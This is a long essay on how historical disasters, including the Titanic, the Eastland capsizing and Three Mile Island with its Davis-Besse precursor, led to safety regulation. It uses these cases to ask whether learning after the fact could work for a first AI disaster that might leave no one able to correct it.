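# Safety rules written after disasters, and whether AI's first disaster can be survived

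## How disasters lead to safety rules

A safety regime is the set of laws, regulators, standards and inspections that govern one hazard, such as passenger shipping or nuclear power. Governments wrote many of today's regimes after disasters. Lifeboat rules followed the sinking of the Titanic, reactor rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island, and new chemical and banking laws followed the gas leak at Bhopal and the financial crisis of 2008. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), the historian Edward Balleisen traces this pattern to the nineteenth century, when mining accidents led to workplace safety rules in the United States and Europe, railway accidents to compulsory safety equipment, and cholera to public health regimes.

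Some people expect institutions to correct harms from artificial intelligence (AI) as they arise, as happened with earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of this view, adaptive optimism, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. An adaptive optimist need not think that AI is safe, only that people will learn from its failures in time to prevent worse ones.

If safety rules usually follow disasters, they may require people and institutions to survive those disasters. The Titanic sank, but Parliament, the shipyards and several hundred witnesses survived. Whether their survival mattered depends on how a disaster leads to a law.

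### From harm to law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful, widely noticed events that put a hazard on the political agenda. Before such an event, there is usually little to put it there. In *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret* (2014), the economist Lori Bennear calls the typical pattern "policy regret", in which the public hardly presses for reform before an extreme event and presses hard after it. The earlier silence is fairly reasonable, because a voter gains almost nothing by studying an unlikely accident. The firms that would pay for precautions, however, have every reason to follow the subject closely.

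For a while after a disaster, news coverage lets people learn about the hazard with almost no effort. On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, the economist Matthew Kahn (2007) counted New York Times articles about oil spills. From 1989 to 1991, the newspaper ran about 308 more a year than expected from the amount of oil spilled and the general trend.

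The next step is to find out what went wrong. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) recounts that after Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in 2005, a bipartisan commission found that the levee system's designers had planned for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe storms. A finding like this makes the remedy fairly clear.

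Drafting the remedy takes longer, but in many cases people have done it before the disaster. John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how subjects reach the American political agenda, used the term "policy window" for the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a rule can pass. In his account the three develop more or less separately. Specialists work on proposals for years, with or without a crisis, and wait for a window. The two chambers of Congress had disagreed over a national scheme for oil-spill liability since 1975, and the Exxon Valdez spill gave them a reason to settle. The House then passed its bill by 375 votes to 5, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made the owners and operators of facilities liable for cleanup and damages. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland includes existing, usable policy ideas among the conditions for change,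 along with media attention, advocacy groups and an event that matters to a large part of the public.

The opportunity for reform after a disaster is short because attention fades. In Kahn's counts, newspaper coverage of each disaster he tracked fell to nothing within about three years. Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings fell from 52 in the Congress that sat when the accident happened in 1979 to three in the Congress that sat eight years later. Balleisen estimates that crisis-driven change often takes a decade or more, because both the causes and the new policies are complicated. A legislature can pass a statute while the public is watching, but officials will often write the detailed rules, and argue over them with the industry, after most of the public has stopped paying attention.

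### What has to survive the disaster

Each step in this sequence depends on something that the disaster might have destroyed. There are four such things.

A disaster can lead to useful safety rules only if there are people to respond to it, including victims and witnesses who can testify, engineers who understand the system, and voters who can be angry about what happened. These people need legislatures, courts and regulators that still function and still have power over whoever caused the harm. Those institutions need evidence, such as wreckage, records or testimony, to work out the cause. Someone must also still be able to stop, alter or withdraw the thing that a new rule governs, or the rule is useless.

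A disaster is survivable if the people and institutions that can learn from it and write rules are still alive and working afterward. A horrifying accident that kills thousands can still be survivable in this sense.

An irrecoverable failure is one after which no correction is possible, because the people who would make it are dead, powerless or unable to reverse the harm. Every fatal accident does some harm that nobody can reverse, but a failure is irrecoverable only if the harm continues or has removed the means of stopping it. A society could still have its parliament and engineers after such a failure, but be unable to control the process that harmed it.

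A disaster is legible when people can trace its cause clearly enough, and agree on it widely enough, to show what should change. Tracing the cause doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Restoring reason*, Sheila Jasanoff compares how India, Britain and the United States learned from technological catastrophes, including Bhopal. She argues that publics have their own ways of making sense of a disaster, which she calls civic epistemologies, and that states display and reaffirm these when they make decisions about risk. If she is right, the same physical evidence could settle the cause of a disaster in one country but not in another.

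The causes of a disaster need to be legible because an angry public will get a law either way, and that law may address the wrong problem. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that government can do better after a disaster only if citizens and officials make "clear-headed appraisals of what truly broke down". After September 11, 2001, for example, the United States rebuilt much of its emergency management around terrorism. *Thomas A. Birkland*, a profile from the Scholars Strategy Network, links that shift to the erosion of disaster management capacity that Katrina exposed. Birkland (2009) notes that mass-casualty events create pressure to "do something", and asks whether policy makers drew the correct lessons. The response to the attacks left the country worse prepared for Katrina, even though the people, the institutions and the option to change course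 had all survived.

Some countries try to ensure in advance that evidence will be collected after a disaster, by keeping permanent investigators such as the American National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board. Balleisen suggests an independent agency of this kind for investigating crises, instead of appointing a new commission each time. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, distinguishes learning to prepare for a crisis from preparing to learn from one. A permanent agency is a way to do the second, provided it survives the disaster.

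### How often disasters change rules

It is widely believed that disasters lead to regulation, but for a long time few people checked. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier complaint that scholars have hardly examined the belief because it is so widely held. The chapter concludes *Policy Shock*, a collection of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan.

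They tentatively cite mass shootings in the United States, Hurricane Katrina and Hurricane Sandy as crises that produced no significant regulatory change. In Katrina's case, the commission had identified a specific fault in the levees, but that was evidently not enough to change the rules much. They also point out that regulation can be introduced without a crisis, as the American programme against acid rain was in 1990.

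Even when governments respond to a disaster, they may change little. The editors describe responses ranging from gestures that hide inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. Balleisen's list of factors that separate significant from cosmetic change begins with how much effort a government had already put into stalled reforms. It also includes the severity of the harm, the presence of clear villains and victims, and whether people think the crisis has implications for them. This last factor depends partly on distance and partly on technology, since a government can decide that an accident at a foreign reactor of a different design holds no lessons for its own. Several crises in a row also strengthen the political impulse for change and give specialists a chance to refine their ideas. When Balleisen presented the list, four years after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he classed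 the spill, with a question mark, as a case of limited or cosmetic change.

Birkland's two books compare fields of policy and reach compatible results. *After Disaster* covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For most disasters, heavier damage and more news coverage went with more attention to the problems that the event revealed. The results of that attention varied a good deal with the internal politics of each field. *Lessons of Disaster* covers aviation security, the September 11 attacks, earthquakes and hurricanes. A legislature can change a policy without having learned anything, and a 2007 review, also titled *Lessons of Disaster*, identifies this distinction between change and learning as central to the book. Birkland's model of learning relies on experience that accumulates from earlier events. This should worry an adaptive optimist, because if a field learns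 by going through several disasters, the next few have to be survivable as well as the first.

Kahn's study of Congress tests the mechanism most directly. He examined whether members of the House of Representatives voted differently on bills connected with five well-known disasters: the discovery of toxic waste under the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State, Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez. His data cover 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had selected as important and scored. Fifteen of them concerned one of the five disasters and came soon after it. Kahn compared each member's votes on those fifteen bills with the same member's votes on other environmental bills that year, which controls for the member's usual leanings and the general mood of the year.

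The average member was 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the fifteen disaster bills than on the rest, and 2.1 points more likely not to vote at all. If disasters shock legislators into supporting regulation, members should have been more likely to take the pro-environment side on those bills.

Kahn thinks this is because of who writes the bills. Sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side in about 73 per cent of their votes over the whole period, compared with about 57 per cent for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. On this account, committed environmentalists used the period after a disaster to propose more than they could otherwise have hoped for, and the average member would not go that far. For the votes up to 1998, where Kahn knew the sponsors' names, controlling for the sponsor's record shrank the gap from 3.3 points to 0.7, which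 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap also varied widely between disasters. Members were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on bills that followed Love Canal, and 27 points less likely to do so on bills that followed Chernobyl.

Two House votes on nuclear liability are especially strong evidence against the idea that disasters convert opponents. In 1975, before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the House voted on raising the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. It voted on a similar measure in 1987, after both disasters. Of the 129 members who took part in both votes, five moved from opposition to support and 25 moved from support to opposition.

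Kahn's results undermine the idea that a catastrophe changes legislators' minds. A disaster gets the subject onto the floor, but legislators then mostly divide along the same lines as before. The results don't show that disasters fail to produce laws, because the League generally leaves out votes on which everybody agrees, so the sample leans towards contested bills. It omits, for example, the House's vote of 350 to 10 to spend more on nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island.

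The programmes that followed the five disasters also differed enormously in size. Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste that followed Love Canal, had cost about $30 billion by 2000. The public register of toxic emissions that followed Bhopal received $6.6 million in 2004, out of an Environmental Protection Agency budget of more than $8 billion. Kahn attributes the difference mainly to practical needs rather than the scale of the suffering. Thousands of waste sites had no owner left to fine, so the government had to clean them up itself, whereas a working factory will respond to penalties and bad publicity.

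A different criticism is that disasters change rules too readily. *Oversight in Hindsight* (Coglianese and Carrigan, 2012) examines American regulation after the financial crisis, the Deepwater Horizon spill and a mine explosion in West Virginia that killed 29 people. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013), Coglianese and Carrigan argue that politicians blame regulation first, act on incomplete facts, and use the disaster to promote pet projects that had stalled for lack of public support. The resulting rules can contribute to later disasters. A disaster also does not prove that the rules were at fault, because any activity that is not banned carries some risk, and an accident can happen under a system that works as designed.

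The pet projects are the same thing as Kingdon's ready proposals. A draft written years before a disaster lets a legislature act before attention fades, but its author may have had a different problem in mind. The legal scholar Roberta Romano, whose argument appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, proposes addressing this in financial law with sunset clauses, under which a crisis-driven statute expires unless legislators renew it. They could then reconsider the statute after tempers had cooled. But sunset clauses also make good rules easier to lose, so support for them will depend on whether keeping bad rules or losing good ones seems the greater danger.

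### The selection problem

A more basic problem with the historical record is that people remember disasters that led to famous laws, partly because of the laws, and tend to forget disasters that led to none.

Adaptive optimism is a prediction about what will happen after a disaster, so testing it requires knowing how often disasters lead to major laws. The familiar examples start from the laws and show only that disasters came before them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred industrial accidents of similar size occur, that ten of them lead to a major law, and that no major law passes without an accident. Someone who looked only at the ten laws would find an accident behind every one and could easily conclude that accidents reliably produce laws, even though ninety of the hundred accidents did not.

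Studies of how disasters lead to safety rules tend to select disasters that were widely publicised or were followed by new rules. Balleisen and colleagues say they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how change happens, not whether it does. Their book therefore cannot be used to estimate how often disasters lead to regulatory change. Matejova's *Silver Linings* presents oil spills as turning points for institutions, based on three spills chosen from the "most impactful" in recent history. Kahn's five events were all national news. A United Nations University book on industrial disasters describes its cases as a selection of the most widely publicised, and mentions what such a selection leaves out. Many other dioxin releases preceded the one at Seveso, Italy, which Balleisen lists among the origins of modern chemical safety regulation.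 Some may have involved more dioxin, but people remember Seveso, which was the first in peacetime to affect a large civilian population.

In principle, a historian could work out how often accidents lead to safety laws by listing every accident above a certain size and counting the laws that followed. But the list would still include no disaster that killed everyone able to write about it, because human history contains none. However many disasters people have survived and learned from, those precedents cannot show that the next one will also leave survivors.

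Famous cases are still worth studying because they show what was needed when a disaster did lead to safety rules. Four questions help identify those conditions. What survived the event? Could investigators find the cause, and did the people who mattered accept their answer? What changed as a result? Did the change last after the hearings and news coverage ended?

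## The Titanic and the lifeboat rules, 1912 to 1915

The British liner Titanic hit an iceberg late on April 14, 1912, on its first voyage, bound for New York, and sank within three hours. Its 20 lifeboats had places for 1,178 of the 2,201 people aboard, and about 1,500 died. The owners had provided more lifeboat places than British law required.

### The scale that stopped at 10,000 tons

In 1894 the Board of Trade, the British government department responsible for merchant shipping, issued a table that set the minimum number of lifeboats by a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. Ships in the table's highest category, "10,000 and upwards", needed 16 boats under davits (the small cranes that lower them), with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. A further rule for emigrant ships raised the total to 9,625 cubic feet, or 962 places at ten cubic feet a person. The Titanic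 measured 46,328 tons and could lawfully carry 3,547 people, so the legal minimum would have provided places for little more than a quarter of them.

These figures come from *Board of Trade's Administration*, a chapter of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry report. When the Board drew up the lifeboat table, the largest emigrant steamer was the Lucania, at 12,952 tons. Shipbuilders then built much larger ships, but the Board did not change the table for 18 years.

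Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser for most of that time, told the inquiry why. He had concluded from the casualty figures that Atlantic steamers were "the safest mode of travel in the world", and he thought a government department should not impose rules on them "as long as the record was a clean one". He added that newer ships were stronger, that the companies had agreed on routes that reduced the risk from ice, and that many ships now had wireless. In his view, more boats would clutter the decks and need extra crew with nothing else to do, and shipowners were already exceeding the scale voluntarily.

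The inquiry saw "much force" in this explanation but held that it didn't justify the delay. A clean record is evidence that sinkings are rare, but very poor evidence of how many people will die the first time a ship four times the size of the Lucania sinks. Unlike the voters in Bennear's account of policy regret, Chalmers had a duty to think about such an accident, but he too saw no reason to act before it happened.

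Other officials had noticed the problem decades earlier. In 1886 three of the Board's officers examined emigrant ships under an 1855 law that required no ship to carry boats for more than 216 people. They recommended doubling that requirement and persuading owners to carry enough collapsible boats and rafts for everyone else. The next year a House of Commons committee wanted the law to make every seagoing passenger ship carry whatever boats and other equipment would best provide for everyone aboard in moderate weather. Parliament passed an act in 1888, apparently in response, but the table the Board issued six years later also had a ceiling.

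The Board finally took up the question in February 1911, after a member of Parliament asked about the size of modern ships. Its principal ship surveyor, Mr. Archer, drafted a scale that would have given the Titanic lifeboat places for about 2,490 people, more than were aboard when it sank. He also proposed letting ships with good watertight compartments carry fewer boats, which would have cut the figure to 1,750. An advisory committee reported that July, but the table had not changed when the Titanic sailed nine months later. So reformers already had proposals, some of them 26 years old, when the sinking made change politically possible.

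### What the investigators had to work with

The US Senate opened its inquiry on April 19, four days after the sinking. Daugherty recounts that Senator William Alden Smith of Michigan, who led it, hurried partly because he feared that witnesses would go home to England before anyone could question them. His subcommittee had the power to summon them. It heard 86 witnesses over 18 days, according to the US Senate Committee on Commerce's *"Titanic" Disaster*. One was J. Bruce Ismay, the chairman of the company that ran the ship, who had escaped in a lifeboat. He told the senators that the Titanic had undergone only six or seven hours of trials, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Titanic* (2023).

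The senators found that the shortage of boats was only part of the problem. A press summary of their report, reproduced by the Virtual Museum of the City of San Francisco, gives 706 survivors from boats that could have carried 1,176. About 470 places went unused, enough for nearly a third of those who died. Nobody sounded a general alarm, and many of the crew had joined a few hours before sailing and did not know their stations. The United States Senate Inquiry's *Abandoning Ship* describes officers who had no system for loading the boats and no instructions on how many people each should take. More boats would have helped, but a crew that had practised with the existing ones could also have saved hundreds more people.

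The British inquiry opened on May 2 under Lord Mersey, a judge. The *Annex to the Report* of the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry records 97 witnesses and 37 public sittings. Although the Board of Trade had requested the investigation and written its 26 questions, one of which concerned the Board's own rules, Mersey's court criticised the Board over the lifeboat table. *Report of a Formal Investigation* (Mersey, 1912) attributes the loss of the ship to the collision with the iceberg, caused by excessive speed.

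Investigators could reach these findings without the wreck, which lay nearly four kilometres down. About 700 people had survived, including officers and crew who could describe the bridge and the boats. Other ships had sent the Titanic ice warnings by wireless and had received its distress calls, so the senators could compare what the captain knew with what he did, and establish that he waited 15 or 20 minutes after the collision before ordering a call for help. Both governments were intact, and the shipping companies still had fleets in which they could install more boats, so all four of the things that must survive a disaster had survived.

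### New rules and a long postponement

Before the end of April 1912, the US Steamboat Inspection Service, which certified passenger vessels, issued a circular that based the lifeboat requirement on the number of passengers instead of tonnage. The Radio Act, passed in August, required radio stations and operators to hold federal licences and gave distress calls priority over other messages. American ships also began to patrol for ice in the North Atlantic.

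An international agreement took longer. Delegates from 13 countries met in London in November 1913 and signed the first Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) on January 20, 1914. Its basic rule, as Maritime History of the Great Lakes reproduces it from a trade journal of that April, was that a ship may never have more people aboard than it has places in lifeboats and on rafts. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* lists the other main duties. Every crew member had to have an emergency task, with drills before and during the voyage. Inspectors had to examine ships during construction and every year afterwards. The larger classes of ship had to keep a continuous radio watch. The Californian, the ship nearest the Titanic, had not kept one because its only operator had gone to bed. The convention also made the ice patrol permanent, under American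 control, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Safety at Sea*.

On August 10, 1914, six days after entering the First World War, Britain passed a law to carry out the convention. Only five countries ratified the convention. Britain did so that December, but the Foreign Secretary attached a note reserving the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. The British law was due to take effect on July 1, 1915. A month earlier, the government postponed it to January 1916 (Hansard, 1915).

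Each postponement could last no more than a year, so the government had to keep renewing them, and it did so long after the war. An order in The London Gazette (1928) put the law off again, to January 1930. The war explains the first few delays but can't directly explain one ordered ten years after the armistice. Marine Review's *International Conference of 1929 Agrees on All Measures to Increase Safety* (1929) reported that no country had ever brought the convention fully into force, although some had applied parts of it on their own.

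Sources disagree about whether the treaty formally took effect. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*, a treaty record, lists it as in force from July 1, 1915, but the *History of life-saving appliances requirements* from the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, reports that the war prevented this. Both could be right if the treaty formally took effect among the five countries while their domestic laws stayed suspended. In practice, passengers in the 1920s depended on whatever rules each country had adopted on its own.

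A second conference agreed on a new convention in 1929, 17 years after the sinking, a delay consistent with Balleisen's estimate. Governments replaced it in 1948, 1960 and 1974, and have amended the 1974 version ever since. The National Archives says it now has 168 signatories with 99 per cent of the world's shipping. The change lasted only because governments returned to it after the public's anger had passed, and they had time to do so because the danger was not growing much worse in the meantime.

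### A remedy without the whole cause

Mersey's inquiry concluded that the ship had sunk whole, although some survivors had testified that it broke apart on the surface. An expedition revealed the error in this official British account 73 years later, in 1985, when it found the wreck with the bow and the stern lying some 600 metres apart.

This did not harm the lifeboat rules. The case for giving everyone a lifeboat place depended on three facts that nobody disputed: a large modern liner could sink, people in freezing water would die quickly, and help might arrive too late. Those facts are the same whether the hull breaks or stays in one piece. Lifeboats are also useful after a fire or a collision with another ship, so the people who wrote the rule did not need to expect another iceberg. The continuous radio watch was also useful in any emergency, since a distress call can bring help whatever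 has gone wrong.

Changing the hull to prevent a sinking is a different problem, because a designer needs to know how the old hull failed. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry was more cautious here. The first item in its *Recommendations* asks a committee of specialists to study whether a double skin or extra watertight walls would be desirable and practicable, but does not prescribe either.

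People can therefore understand a disaster well enough to act on it even when part of its cause is unknown or misunderstood. This helps the adaptive optimist, who doesn't have to promise a complete explanation of every failure. But people must know at least one step between the first fault and the deaths, and have a way to interrupt it. They also need to know how the remedy will affect the system they add it to. Lifeboats, for example, are heavy and usually sit near the top of a ship, so adding them can make it less stable.

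### Did lifeboats capsize the Eastland?

On July 24, 1915, the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over beside its dock in the Chicago River with 2,500 passengers aboard, most of them on their way to a company picnic. The accident killed 844 people. Historian George Hilton's *Eastland* (1995) argues that the boats and rafts added after the Titanic disaster helped make the ship unstable. If Hilton is right, a safety rule contributed to hundreds of deaths, a more serious harm than the cost and poor design that critics complain of in financial laws passed in haste after a crisis.

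Marine Review (1915) explained the physics that September. When a ship tilts, the centre of the submerged part of its hull shifts towards the lower side, and the water pushes up through that centre. A vertical line through it crosses the ship's centreline at a point called the metacentre. The ship's weight and the push of the water together turn it upright if its centre of gravity is below the metacentre, and roll it further over if its centre of gravity is above. Any load on an upper deck raises the centre of gravity by an amount that depends on the load's weight and height.

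The timing supports Hilton. In early July the owners added three lifeboats and six rafts to the hurricane deck, at the top of the ship, and three weeks later the Eastland capsized. It was carrying its new full load for the first time, according to the description of Hilton's book at Menrva Books (1996), which calls the changes the "final straw".

But the Eastland had been dangerous for years. In *Remembering the Eastland* (2015), Christensen, a retired Coast Guard captain, traces the trouble to its construction, when the builders apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck without testing the result. The ship nearly capsized in July 1904, eight years before the Titanic sank. In the spring of 1915, the owners also laid between 30 and 60 tons of concrete over rotting decks, while the new boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons. Because the concrete sat lower, each ton reduced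 the ship's stability less than a ton of lifeboats did, but there was far more of it.

The additional passengers also mattered. The Eastland's limit had risen from 2,000 in 1913 to 2,500. At an assumed 140 pounds each, 500 people weigh 35 tons, more than twice as much as the boats and rafts, and many of them would have stood on the upper decks.

The courts instead blamed the engineer. In 1935 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that he had mishandled the water tanks that steadied the ship, which was otherwise "seaworthy in every respect". Judge FitzHenry (1935) wrote in *The Eastland* that the court had to accept such findings if any substantial evidence supported them. The case was also about whether the owner could limit what it paid the victims' families, so the ruling is weak evidence about the ship's design. If filling the wrong tanks was enough to capsize the ship at its dock,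 it had very little stability to spare.

History News Network's *The Eastland Disaster, An Overlooked Sequel to the Titanic* (2005) presents a bolder version of Hilton's argument, quoting David Mayer's claim that the Eastland disaster "was caused by the government's reaction" to the Titanic. Mayer blames the Seamen's Act of 1915, which required more boats and rafts on American passenger ships. Lochbaum, in *What is the "Eastland Phenomena"?*, writes that the owners were complying with the new SOLAS laws. But neither law applied to the owners that July, because the United States had not ratified SOLAS and the Seamen's Act would not take effect until November.

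The owners added the boats early so that they could carry more people. The 1912 circular had tied the number of passengers allowed to the number of places in boats and on rafts, which had already reduced the Eastland's limit by 200 passengers a trip. The owners could have left the ship alone and sold fewer tickets, but the rules had made extra weight on the top deck profitable, and no rule required anyone to check whether the ship could bear it. The boats probably contributed to the capsizing, and regulation gave the owners a reason to install them. A full explanation also has to include the concrete, the ballast tanks and 11 years of warnings.

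Congress passed the Seamen's Act almost three years after the Titanic sank, so the law was not especially hasty. In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of a Great Lakes shipping line, told a Senate committee that the bill would make ships top-heavy and that one would probably capsize. His commercial interest may be why the warning had little effect, but Congress could have addressed it by requiring a stability test along with the lifeboats.

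Such a test was not difficult. Within two weeks of the accident the city of Chicago demanded one for large lake steamers, and a naval expert had workers load 7,500 hundred-pound sandbags onto the Christopher Columbus and shift them to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees but did not capsize. Federal inspectors had lacked both the authority to order such tests and the staff to do the calculations. In a preliminary report less than two weeks after the capsizing, a federal board of inquiry recommended that naval architects approve passenger ships' plans, stability and any later alterations. Congress tightened control over passenger numbers in 1917, and the board's other recommendations eventually became law too. The board never completed a final report on the cause, because a grand jury's criminal investigation restricted what it could do.

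## Three Mile Island: a reactor accident with an ignored precursor

Like the Eastland's owners, the American nuclear industry had a warning, which came 18 months before its worst accident. This time engineers studied it and understood it correctly, but nobody passed their conclusions on to the people who needed them.

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. About half of the reactor's core melted, but nobody died. The accident is still the most serious at an American commercial nuclear plant, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

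### How a stuck valve melted the core

A reactor core consists of thin metal rods filled with uranium fuel. Splitting uranium atoms heats the water that pumps push past the rods. This water heats the water in a second, separate loop, producing steam that drives a turbine. High pressure keeps the water in the first loop liquid far above its usual boiling point.

Operators can stop the splitting of atoms within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat because the leftover fragments are radioactive. A shut-down reactor therefore still needs water over its core, so a leak from the first loop can be very dangerous.

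That morning the pumps feeding water to the second loop stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room went out, which showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

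Emergency pumps started about two minutes later and began to replace the lost water, but within a few more minutes the operators cut them back, which turned a leak into a disaster. The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, because the designers had assumed that the vessel around it would always be full. They relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first loop. The pressurizer holds water under a cushion of steam, which keeps the loop's pressure steady. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the loop boiled and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so its level rose even though the reactor as a whole was losing water.

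The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small disturbance could send a damaging surge of pressure through the pipes. When they saw the level rising, they reduced the flow. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest.

The main coolant pumps then began to shake because they were moving a mixture of steam and water, so the operators switched them off. The top of the core boiled dry and overheated. The valve had been open for more than two hours when a supervisor who had just arrived suspected a leak and closed a backup valve on the same pipe. Restoring steady cooling took many more hours.

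Officials outside the plant did not know that the core had melted, according to the NRC, and their public statements changed from day to day. The historian J. Samuel Walker took the chapter titles of *Three Mile Island* (2004) from what people said at the time, including "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" for Thursday and "Going to Hell in a Handbasket" for Friday. That Friday, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area.

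### The radiation and its effects

The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation from the accident. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. The highest dose to anyone at the edge of the site would have been below 100 millirem. Government agencies took thousands of samples of air, water, milk, soil and food, and found only very low levels of radioactive material from the reactor. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh concluded that the release had negligible effects on physical health.

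The epidemiologist Steve Wing and his colleagues disagreed after reanalysing the Columbia data in 1997. They found more lung cancer and leukaemia where the radioactive plume had probably been strongest, and argued that the official dose estimates must have been too low. Doses of about 1 millirem could not plausibly cause an increase that a study of this size would detect, so their argument depends on radiation that the monitors missed. In December 2003 a federal appeals court dismissed 2,000 people's claims against the plant's former owners because the plaintiffs had not shown that they received enough radiation to harm them, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI.

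The commission President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate the accident concluded that its main health effect was mental distress. Some of that distress came from days of contradictory official statements.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from Babcock & Wilcox, which also supplied Three Mile Island. The water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised the valve was open, and they closed the backup valve. The fuel was unharmed because the reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power and there was much less heat to remove.

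Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Joseph Kelly, to look into it. On November 1 he wrote to colleagues suggesting that the company advise its customers on when to leave the emergency pumps running. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, wrote a stronger memo warning that if the plant had been at full power, the same actions could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He asked the company to tell operators not to cut back the pumps just because the pressurizer was filling.

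The instructions had to go through the department that dealt with customers. Staff there worried that Dunn's advice might cause the opposite problem, a completely full system. In August 1978 their manager, Donald Hallman, asked another department to settle the question. He received no written answer, and the company did not send the instructions until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Other people had noticed the same danger. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, worked out independently that the pressurizer level could mislead operators during a small leak. The Authority, a federal utility, was buying Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in 1978. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, had struggled for months to interest his superiors in problems at Davis-Besse. He finally took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners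 on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

Many people hope that a new technology's small failures will teach the right lessons before a large one happens, and the incident at Davis-Besse should have been close to the best case. It hurt nobody, the evidence was intact, and the company that designed the reactor had correctly identified the danger within five months. The remedy was a page of instructions. The operators were left uninformed, though nobody at the company decided this, because two departments had a technical disagreement with no deadline and nobody responsible for settling it.

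Dunn's memorandum stands out more now than it did in 1978, when the industry and the NRC were dealing with thousands of fault reports a year, most of which led to nothing. This makes the problem worse for an adaptive optimist. If important warnings look much like unimportant ones, an industry can have all the information it needs and still miss the important warning. A harmless failure also attracts little news coverage, so the public doesn't press anyone to sort through the reports. In Birkland's terms, Davis-Besse was a precursor but never became a focusing event.

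Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to reforms before anything worse happened in the United States, so an optimist could fairly say that it was itself the small failure. But the accident was small largely because the reactor stood inside a thick concrete building designed to hold in radioactive material. The country could learn from a melted core because engineers had already prepared for an emergency that no American commercial plant had yet had.

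### What the investigators found, and when

All four things that must survive a disaster survived this one. The operators could testify, the plant had recorded much of what happened, and the NRC still had authority over every other reactor in the country. Unit 1, the reactor next door, was undamaged. It restarted after a shutdown of several years and ran until September 2019.

Carter's 12-member commission, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, reported in October 1979, seven months after the accident. The Kemeny Commission found that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not intervened wrongly. But it traced the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It also found that engineers and regulators had concentrated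 on large, sudden pipe breaks, which automatic systems could handle, rather than on small leaks, which develop slowly and give people more chances to make mistakes.

The commission was especially critical of the NRC. It concluded that the agency was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had neglected the safety of the ones already running, and that it had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the agency's five commissioners, but Carter kept the five-member structure and gave the chairman more power.

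The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year, and in May 1980 it published an action plan. Some of its requirements addressed specific faults at Three Mile Island. Plants had to install indicators that showed the actual position of relief valves, and instruments that warned operators when the core was not being cooled enough. Each shift also needed access to an adviser with engineering training. The NRC's list of reforms also includes broader changes, such as an operations centre staffed around the clock, emergency drills with state and local agencies, and at least two resident inspectors for every plant, who live nearby and work only at that plant. The NRC had begun the resident inspector programme in 1977 and expanded it after the accident.

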